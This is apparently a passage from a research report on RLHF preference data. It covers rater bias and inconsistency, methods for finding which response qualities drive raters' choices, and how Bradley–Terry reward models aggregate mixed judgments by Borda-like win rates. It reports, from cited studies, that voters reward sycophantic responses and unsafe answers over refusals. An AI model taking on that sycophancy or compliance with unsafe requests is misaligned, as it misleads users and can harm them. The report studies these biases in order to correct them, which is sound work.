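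Little direct evidence exists on how social approval affects people who compare AI responses. A brief search found no experiment in which raters judged the same pairs both privately and under observation. Such an experiment could randomly assign raters to choose between plans A and B either anonymously or under their own names. If 60% of the anonymous raters and 70% of the named ones chose B, the 10-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of having an audience.

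The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which people acted more fairly when they trained an AI, even without the webcam icon. But they still knew researchers would record their choices, so they may have wanted to make a good impression.

In the study of paired online comments, older and younger raters differed in one direction when giving their own views and in the opposite direction when guessing the average American's. This also hints that some raters may have exaggerated their own principles, but raters who sincerely hold a stricter standard than they expect of others could produce the same pattern, and the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

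Checks on labelling work may encourage raters to make respectable choices. Raters who know about checks such as AlpacaFarm's agreement test or NVIDIA's written justifications have a reason to choose the answer that is easiest to defend. For example, someone who favours plan A for its larger total may choose plan B because it is easier to write that B treats both people equally. This is a conjecture, since neither project tested it.

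Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question, which can also make labels inconsistent. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters without an opinion might give the respectable answer, but confusion or the wording of the question could also explain these reversals.

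A question about approval can mix private liking with public support. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked 100 people which of two answers they would prefer to "like or endorse", but someone might enjoy an answer they wouldn't want to endorse. Each pair contained an answer from a real website and one from an AI model. The AI answer won 60.4% of the 134 pairs, although participants judged it less human-like than the website answer in 93.3% of pairs. Participants made both judgments on the same screen, so one could have influenced the other.

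The same study found a gap between what AI models write to attract engagement and what attracts it in practice. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then had AI models write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. When aiming for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, emotional appeal and memorable expression were more strongly associated with votes, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

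A predictor trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers almost perfectly by their intended engagement (correlation 0.95), but its rankings of real answers were almost unrelated to votes (−0.07). This gap concerns the models' writing and doesn't measure whether the 100 participants' choices matched real votes, which also depend on who sees an answer and when.

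## How to find out which quality moved the choice

Raters may pick the same response because it does more good, divides things more fairly, rewards the right person or pleases them. Telling these reasons apart requires accounting for confounds, which are qualities that vary with the one being measured, so that either could explain the choice.

Suppose raters compare plan B, which gives two people 5 units each, with plan E, which gives them 7 and 1. B has the larger total (10 versus 8) and the smaller gap (0 versus 6). If 73% of raters choose B, they may be responding to the total, the gap or both.

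More labels don't help if the fairer plan always does more good in this way. Let $a$ be the amount that each extra unit of total adds to the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance that raters pick a plan divided by the chance that they don't). Let $b$ be the amount that each extra unit of gap takes away. A 73% majority has log-odds of about 1, so the votes for B over E establish only that

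$$2a + 6b = 1$$

This equation holds both for raters who care only about the total ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0$) and for raters who care only about the gap ($a = 0$, $b = 1/6$). With a million votes, we would know the 73% more precisely but still couldn't rule out either possibility.

Which quality raters judged matters when the fairer plan does less good. Plan A (10 and 2) has 2 units more in total than B, but its gap is 8 units larger. Raters who care only about the total would choose A over B 73% of the time, compared with 21% for raters who care only about the gap. A reward model trained only on comparisons between B and E could favour either A or B.

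Pairs in real datasets vary more than this, so a regression usually returns a separate weight for each quality. But if no rater had to give up some of the total to get a smaller gap, those weights depend heavily on the assumption that every unit counts the same.

### Crossed pairs

In a crossed pair, each option is better on one quality and worse on another. Plans A and B are a crossed pair because A has the larger total and B has the smaller gap. Plan C gives each person 4, so B and C differ in total but not in gap, and votes between them measure how much raters care about the total alone.

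With both kinds of pair, a logistic model can estimate the two weights:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ chosen over } j)}{P(j \text{ chosen over } i)} = a\,(\text{total}_i - \text{total}_j) - b\,(\text{gap}_i - \text{gap}_j)$$

The percentages in this table are invented.

| Pair | Difference in total | Difference in gap | Votes for the first plan | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 2 | 0 | 73% | 1 |
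| A or B | 2 | 8 | 27% | −1 |

The votes between B and C give $2a = 1$, so each unit of total adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A's larger total should therefore add 1 to its log-odds against B. The observed log-odds are −1, so the gap of 8 must have subtracted 2, which makes $b = 0.25$. These raters would give up half a unit of total to reduce the gap by one unit.

The weights also predict choices that nobody has made yet. Plan D gives 9 and 6, so it has 5 more in total than B and a gap of 3. Its log-odds against B should be 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, so about 85% of raters should choose it, and the formula is wrong if far fewer do.

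With 100 independent choices on each pair, the 95% range would run from about 0.28 to 0.72 for $a$ and from 0.17 to 0.33 for $b$. That is enough to establish that the gap matters, but not to estimate its effect precisely.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every unit of benefit as equally valuable, which may be wrong if the units are payments. Suppose again that welfare rises with the logarithm of the payment and that raters care only about total welfare. If they choose B over C 73% of the time, they will choose A over B about 38% of the time, not 27%. A hundred choices on each pair would barely distinguish 38% from 27%. If the value of extra units fell a little faster, raters with no interest in equality would choose B over C exactly 73% of the time and A over B exactly 27% of the time.

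Comparisons between A, B and C, like those between any two-person plans, can't separate a dislike of gaps from concern for the worse-off person, because the gap always equals the total minus twice the smaller share. Plans for three people can separate the two. Shares of 9, 3 and 3 have the same total and the same smallest share as shares of 6, 6 and 3, but the gap between the largest and smallest shares is 6 in the first plan and 3 in the second. A rater who considers only the total and the smallest share has no preference between them, while a rater who dislikes that gap picks 6, 6 and 3.

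The plans must also be alike in every other way that matters to raters. If plan B comes with a clearer explanation, raters' preference for clarity will look like a dislike of gaps between what people get. Researchers can use the same wording for both plans and randomise which plan comes first and which person gets more.

Researchers can test whether desert affected the choice by changing who did most of the work while keeping each person's share the same. Half the raters could read that the first person in plan A did most of the work, and the other half that the second person did. The total and the gap between shares are the same in both versions, so if the two groups chose plan A at different rates, that would be evidence that raters considered who deserved more. It wouldn't be conclusive, since raters might also suppose that hard workers need the money more.

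If each plan has a single score, as the formula assumes, raters should split evenly between A and C, because the log-odds of 1 and −1 cancel out. This comparison is a good check on the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it can't identify the qualities behind the scores, because any scoring rule that fits the other two pairs predicts the same split. The weights, like any Bradley–Terry scores, also can't show whether individual raters are undecided or consistently disagree with one another.

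### Finding out how responses differ

Most preference datasets contain written responses, not plans with known totals and gaps, so researchers must work out how the responses differ before they can ask which differences matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find these differences without deciding in advance what to look for.

The method uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one response's list from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from only a few numbers, called features. It has 32 features for the whole dataset but uses about four for a typical pair. A feature's sign indicates which response has more of it.

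The features have no names at this stage, so a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

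Only then do the raters' choices come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The weight $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. Without $\ell$, the weight of any feature common in long responses could include the effect of length.

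Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. Three of them, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, were mentioned earlier. PRISM contains conversations between people from 74 countries and 21 language models. The Reddit data use votes on comments, PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture is training data for an open model. The last column of the table is the change in a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points.

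| Dataset | Features that predict choices | Feature with the largest effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 of 22 | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | 29 of 31 | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 15 of 24 | Goes along with violent or illegal requests (tied with three others) | −14 |
| PRISM | 13 of 23 | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
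| Reddit | 12 of 25 | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7 of 16 | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 15 of 19 | Uses coherent, fluent language | +43 |

Whether a feature helps or hurts a response can depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters disfavored refusals, while raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF disfavored responses that went along with harmful requests.

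### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if it concerns a feature that differs between the two responses, whatever raters think of that feature, and expressed if raters' choices reveal it. If both responses in every pair recommend equal shares, raters can't express a preference for or against equal shares.

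What a dataset can measure depends largely on how its makers generate the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, which differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those responses differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or offered practical steps. Developers can check how their responses differ before paying for labels, because the first two steps of the method don't use them.

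None of the 160 features in the seven datasets concerns how a response divides benefits between people or what anyone deserves. The closest is a Community Alignment feature for leaving out social justice, environmental and AI themes, which raised the win rate by 5 points. Because the feature combines three subjects, the increase is weak evidence about justice.

Raters may still have considered fairness. The pairs may seldom have differed in it, and 32 features are a coarse summary of a large dataset. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct ones with reliable descriptions, up from 24. The features also come from the responses alone, but whether plan A rewards the harder worker depends on who did the work, which may appear only in the prompt.

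### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict which response raters chose. They measured accuracy with the AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. The features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share varied from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features leave most of what predicts a choice in HH-RLHF unexplained.

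The researchers also compared the features with raters' written explanations. In 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly selected inactive features. This supports the claim that the method finds things raters noticed. But the AI judge counted a match even if the rater liked a quality the feature described as absent, so the figure measures agreement on topic but not on direction.

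The strongest test used data from LMArena, where the feature for refusing requests identifies pairs in which one response refuses and the other produces unsafe content. Voters usually choose the unsafe response. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

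This is good evidence that those votes taught the reward model to favour unsafe answers. It is weaker evidence about the voters' reasons, since someone might dislike a refusal or might want the forbidden content. LMArena responses that avoided sexual content had a win rate 14 points lower. The effect remained when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal, so dislike of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

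### Features that only accompany the reason

Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Raters were probably rejecting answers that didn't address the request. One user asked for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and a response talked about renting clothes to reduce waste. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

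In this dataset, sustainability and irrelevance occur together. Developers could separate them by adding crossed pairs, which compare responses that mention sustainability with responses that don't, on questions where it is relevant. Without those pairs, a reward model may learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant, because, as the researchers note, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the choice.

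The regressions hold only length constant, so they can also attribute one feature's effect to another. The researchers partly checked for this by entering the ten strongest features together for each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 still predicted choices. This rules out simple duplication among those features, but a quality that none of them describes could still confound the results.

Which model wrote a response can also be a confound. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, covers more than 50,000 decisive votes between AI models by people in the UK and the US. When all the votes were pooled, a response that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 57%. After the analysts controlled for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell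 to 1.12, or about a 53% chance. Around 60% of the apparent reward for sycophancy therefore came from differences between models.

The pooled figure is larger than the adjusted one, which implies that the models people generally preferred were also somewhat more sycophantic. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so they would make the pooled figure smaller than the adjusted one. Outsiders can't easily find out why the preferred models were more sycophantic, because Prolific doesn't release the conversations and an AI model scored them for sycophancy.

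Asking raters to judge each quality separately may only partly show which one moved their choice. Prolific asked raters for an overall winner and for judgments on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in the five answers. Raters seem to have formed one overall impression that influenced their other answers, which psychologists call a halo effect. In about 17% of the votes, however, the rater preferred the losing response on at least one of the four qualities. Those votes are especially informative because the rater has identified a quality they were willing to give up.

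AI-written explanations also need testing. Prolific showed a language model the winner of each comparison and had it explain the choice. Prolific then turned the explanations into features, such as citing named sources, and had the conversations scored on those features without revealing the winner. Adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. The explanations sounded convincing, but the model had fitted them to outcomes it already knew.

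### Starting from a list of values

Other researchers start with a list of qualities to look for. This helps in studying fairness because the list can include fairness even if few pairs involve it. The results depend on what the list contains and on whether anyone compares the winning response with the losing one.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited three datasets for seven groups of values drawn from philosophy and related fields. Five researchers labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand, giving each the one value that fitted best. They agreed well on a shared sample of 200 (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on the full datasets. In a check of 500 results, 84% were correct.

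Justice and rights were the least common values in every dataset, at 0.04% of items in one, 0.17% in another and 1.76% in HH-RLHF. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets underrepresent such values. But in HH-RLHF, the figures are almost identical for the responses raters chose and those they rejected.

| Value | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
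| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The audit describes what the conversations are about, not what decided the raters' choices. Each item includes the user's question, which is the same for both responses. In one item under justice, for example, the user asks how to buy a slave. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or pieces of words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the reply that the rater was judging. The justice category covers fairness, privacy, restitution for past wrongs and the treatment of animals, so even a difference between chosen and rejected responses wouldn't show whether raters preferred equal shares or shares based on what people deserve.

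In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) scored PRISM responses for toxicity and seven qualities linked to constructive conversation, such as compassion and respect. They used Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text has a given quality. They then estimated, in 7,960 English conversations, how each quality affected a response's rating out of 100 and its chance of getting the highest rating in its group.

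Reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of both. The paper combines them into one measure because well-reasoned responses were usually nuanced as well, and the regression couldn't separate the two. An increase of 0.1 in this measure raised the odds of the highest rating by about 11%. (The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of a full-unit increase by ten, which overstates the effect of a small increase.) Finding out which of the two people valued would require crossed pairs, such as a closely argued response that takes one side and a loosely argued one that considers several.

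In the same set of ratings, more toxic responses got lower ratings on average but were more likely to get the highest rating in their group, mainly in conversations about controversial subjects. A developer who kept only the highest-rated response from each group would therefore see toxicity as an advantage. A possible reason for the discrepancy is that ratings also reflect differences between conversations, while the highest-rated response only has to beat the others to the same prompt. If every response to a hostile question is poor, the one that engages most bluntly may be rated highest.

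A third approach has a language model read individual pairs of responses and propose the list of qualities. Movva and colleagues compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, which works this way, on five datasets. Of the top 50 candidates from each method, 43 features and 28 principles predicted choices. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics, and did not capture LMArena voters' preference for unsafe responses. The researchers were testing their own method against a rival, but the two methods also found different qualities, so a developer could reasonably use both.

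### Asking the same rater again

All of these methods assume that a recorded choice reflects some standard the rater holds. One way to check this is to repeat the question, as in the study of kidney patients. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for cases in which the same person had happened to rate nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM they found 683 such pairs, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

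In 44 of these cases, the prompt, response and model were identical, yet the two ratings differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as ratings without any real opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The answer could look balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent and classified them by their own reading, so the classifications illustrate the kinds of instability but don't measure how common each is.

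Rewording a request tests whether ratings depend on its wording as well as its meaning. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. A rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. With only three pairs, the result depends a good deal on whether readers agree that the wordings are equivalent.

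In PluriHarms, unstable ratings lowered the average harm score instead of averaging out. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent raters therefore raised the average scores, and it reversed the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier.

The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers didn't test whether a reward model trained on the remaining raters would improve, which they call an open question. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting people with different traits.

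A more basic limit of consistency tests is that they don't show whether raters are judging the same quality. Suppose a form asks which response is more helpful. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for advice they can act on. Each may give the same answer every time and so get a perfect score on a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these raters have genuine preferences, but about different things. A developer who sees them disagree may conclude that people want different kinds of assistant, when the problem is that the question was unclear.

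The same applies to the plans. A rater who picks B over A on ten separate days may value equality, give priority to the worse-off person or think that B is easier to defend to a supervisor. Repetition shows that the choice is stable, but crossed pairs are still needed to find the reason for it. Interviews can also help, as can differential item functioning, a technique from educational testing that checks whether groups of people who answer most questions alike differ on a particular one. Researchers can also reword the question, though in the path-wording experiment described earlier, rewording alone seldom moved people to the intended standard.

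### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that asking raters only for facts and applying the standard afterwards doesn't reproduce people's own judgments. A developer might try this to avoid vague words. For example, raters could say whether one person gets much less than another, and a program could then mark every such plan as unfair.

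The researchers invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers saw photographs or comments and said whether each feature was present, without knowing about the rules. If a worker marked any of the three, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another group read the rules and said directly whether the item broke them. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each condition.

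People who judged directly whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than people who judged the facts. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals where the people who judged the facts disagreed with one another, the share was 63%.

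Context alone doesn't explain the gap. People who know the rule also know the context, and an outfit might reveal too much for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore told a third group the context, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but not the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from direct judgments in all four settings.

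The way the researchers combined the answers may explain part of the difference in labels. If people wrongly report each of three absent features 5% of the time, counting any one feature as a violation will produce a false violation about 14% of the time. Balagopalan and colleagues did find that people reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging a rule, but those people marked features as reasons for a verdict they had already given, so someone who had found no violation had little cause to mark any. The study is stronger evidence that the two procedures give different labels than that people see facts differently when a verdict depends on them.

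The difference also appeared in trained models. Classifiers trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations in all four settings, and they predicted people's direct judgments less accurately than classifiers trained on those judgments. This loss of accuracy was comparable to, or greater than, the effect of other choices developers often worry about, such as dataset size.

These were yes-or-no labels on single items, not comparisons between responses, so the size of the effect may differ in preference data, but the risk is similar. Someone can agree that plan A leaves one person with much less and still consider it fair because that person did less of the work or agreed to the terms. A developer who needs to know what raters consider fair has to ask them about fairness, and can use the factual questions to find out which features their verdicts depend on.

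## How mixed judgments are combined into one reward

Suppose 60% of raters judge plans by the total benefit to two people. They rank plan A (10 and 2) first, plan B (5 and 5) second and plan C (4 and 4) last. The other 40% put equality first, so they rank A last because its benefits are unequal, and they rank B above C because B gives both people more. The developer pools their choices and trains one reward model on them.

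Most raters think A is the best plan, so A would win a vote against either of the others. But the reward model gives B the highest score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this by hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they were told to apply, information only they have, and their random errors. In this example, the hidden context is whether a rater judges by total benefit or by equality.

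### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average rate at which it wins against the others.

| Plan | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

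Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Once training has reduced the loss as far as possible, a tiny change to any one score no longer improves the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens only when each option's average predicted win rate equals its average recorded win rate. For $n$ options compared equally often,

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) \;=\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ chosen over } j)$$

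The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by recorded win rate.

For the three plans, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C.

| Pair | Recorded choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, but they give each plan the right average. More data wouldn't correct these errors, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three recorded percentages.

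The original proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly. Many prompts have only two responses, so the average win rate is the result of a single vote. A third response can then affect the scores only through what the model learns from similar responses to other prompts.

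Liu and colleagues describe a common way to adjust for differences between raters, which is to give each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the shared scores. This handles carelessness better than principled disagreement, because a rater who consistently applies a different standard will look less reliable.

### How plan C helps plan B

If the data compared only A and B, A would win 60% of the comparisons and score 0.41 higher. Adding C puts B ahead of A, although no rater ranks C first or changes their mind about A and B. All the raters prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C, so adding C raises B's average win rate and leaves A's at 60%.

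Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem allows some responses to appear more often than others. With these raters, B ranks first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the responses used to form pairs. Suppose a language model writes four versions of the answer recommending A, one answer recommending B and one recommending C. C makes up a sixth of these responses, so A returns to first place. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates are common in generated text, so a reward may depend on how often a model rephrased the same advice.

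An election avoids part of this problem because it has a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that raters see only a sample of the possible responses, only a few raters judge each response, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged.

Raters could exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If a third of the total-benefit raters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 60%, equal to A's, and any further false claims would put A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive. Dai and Fleisig consider it less of a concern than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the outcome is a scoring rule instead of a single winner.

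B may still be the better choice, because every rater places it first or second, while 40% place A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics object that it can therefore favour bland options. A developer might choose such a compromise deliberately, but fitting a standard reward model makes the choice without discussion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every preference-learning objective implies some rule for collective decisions.

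### Small gaps become large differences

Strong training exaggerates small leads, as earlier examples showed. In the exact solution, the policy's odds of recommending B over A are

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} \times e^{(r_B - r_A)/\tau}$$

A score gap of 0.2 and a penalty weight $\tau$ of 0.1 multiply the odds of recommending B by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that initially recommended the two plans equally often would then recommend B 88% of the time.

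The fitted gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds by about 21, which brings B to 95%. If the developer had left C out of the data, A's lead of 0.41 would have brought A to 98%. Including a plan that no rater wanted most can therefore change which of the other two the system recommends almost every time.

The amplification comes from strong training, not from pooling the labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses a system that chooses between two responses with exactly the probabilities the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and people's welfare depends linearly on the features being compared, everyone does as well on average as if a randomly drawn rater had made each choice. For the three plans, with each pair equally common, the system and the randomly drawn raters would both choose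 A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the system would instead choose B over A nearly every time they were compared.

Two reward models that rank every response identically can produce different policies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by that constant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as the weight approaches zero.

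Some systems generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. A formula by Shapira and colleagues implies that only the order of the scores matters in that case. If a system generates four answers, each equally likely to recommend A or B, it will return B 94% of the time, even if B's score is only a thousandth higher.

Amplification also makes small shared biases more serious than large random errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that independent errors average out over many labels, while a systematic shift in raters' judgment can persist into the reward model and the policy. Suppose raters are evenly split between two responses, and then a fifth of them become 10 percentage points more likely to choose the first. The overall split becomes 52 to 48, and at a penalty weight of 0.1 the policy gives the first response 69% of the time. The paper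 proposes this as a mechanism, so the example illustrates a possible effect size rather than an observed one.

### What choices leave out

Whether B deserves its lead depends partly on how strong the raters' preferences are. Suppose each total-benefit rater thinks A is better than B by 1 point, and each equality rater thinks B is better by 10. The average then favours B by 3.4 points. If instead the total-benefit raters prefer A by 10 points and the equality raters prefer B by 1, the average favours A by 5.6 points, even though the recorded choices are the same.

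Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use choices like these to rank options by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving the grants out helps the majority slightly and hurts the minority a great deal, but each preference counts as one choice, however strong it is.

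Their simulation shows how far the ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Each option has a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. The top option is therefore worth 1 on average, but its average win rate is only 55%, compared with 60% for an option worth 0.5 to everyone. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

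When hidden context affects every option in the same way, the two rankings agree except in some unusual cases. Differences in raters' standards seldom affect every option in the same way. In this example, some raters rank plan A best and the rest rank it worst, but all of them rank B above C.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that the problem also arises with a single set of preferences. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large because people choose them equally often.

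This matters when a developer must choose between two versions of a system. Suppose one version gives better medical advice and the other writes more elegantly. Two people could agree about which response is better on every prompt, yet prefer different versions because they weigh the prompts differently. Their labels would be the same, so any method using only those labels would have to pick the same version for both and would disappoint one of them. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof has this form.

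They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A reward based on the amounts tries to match the stated differences:

$$\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

where $w_i$ is what the rater would pay to get $y_i'$ in place of $y_i$.

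In the most direct test, raters compared two simplified models that differed on only three prompts, and also judged the individual responses. A version of DPO that used the amounts favoured the model raters preferred, or one they liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, so the choices alone were usually enough.

When Whitfill and Slocum trained a chatbot on the real data, the method that used the amounts raters would pay and the method that didn't picked the preferred response in new pairs about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When they weighted the pairs by those amounts, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On questions of style, the method that used amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. These results are consistent with the amounts directing training toward the differences raters consider important.

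The amounts could show whether a rater cares more about an unfair plan than about a clumsy sentence. They are less useful for comparing raters, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which removes any overall difference in how strongly raters feel. The two researchers say they aim to serve a single developer's preferences, not to combine those of many people. The payments were also hypothetical, so raters could state large amounts without paying anything.

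### When the majority's choice survives

In the example of the three plans, the reward model fails three standards from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. More than half the raters rank A first, so A is the majority winner. A also beats each rival in a direct vote, so it is the Condorcet winner. A rule is majority consistent if it always ranks a majority winner first, and Condorcet consistent if it always ranks a Condorcet winner first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to match all the direct votes whenever those votes form a ranking, which here is A, B, C.

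Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward model satisfies the pairwise majority and Condorcet standards if exactly one rater labels each pair of responses. Each pair then has a clear winner, and the response that wins the most pairs gets the highest score. Developers often collect data this way because a second label for every pair would double the cost.

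The guarantee covers the recorded labels, which may differ from what most raters want. If the developer asks a different, randomly chosen rater about each pair of plans, B always beats C, but the other two labels depend on which rater answers.

| Label for A or B | Label for A or C | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | A |
| B | A | 24% | B |
| B | C | 16% | B |
| A | C | 24% | All three tie |

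A comes first only 36% of the time, although 60% of raters rank it first. In the last row, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in direct votes, so there is no Condorcet winner. If one rater judged all three pairs, the model would reproduce that rater's ranking, and A would come first 60% of the time.

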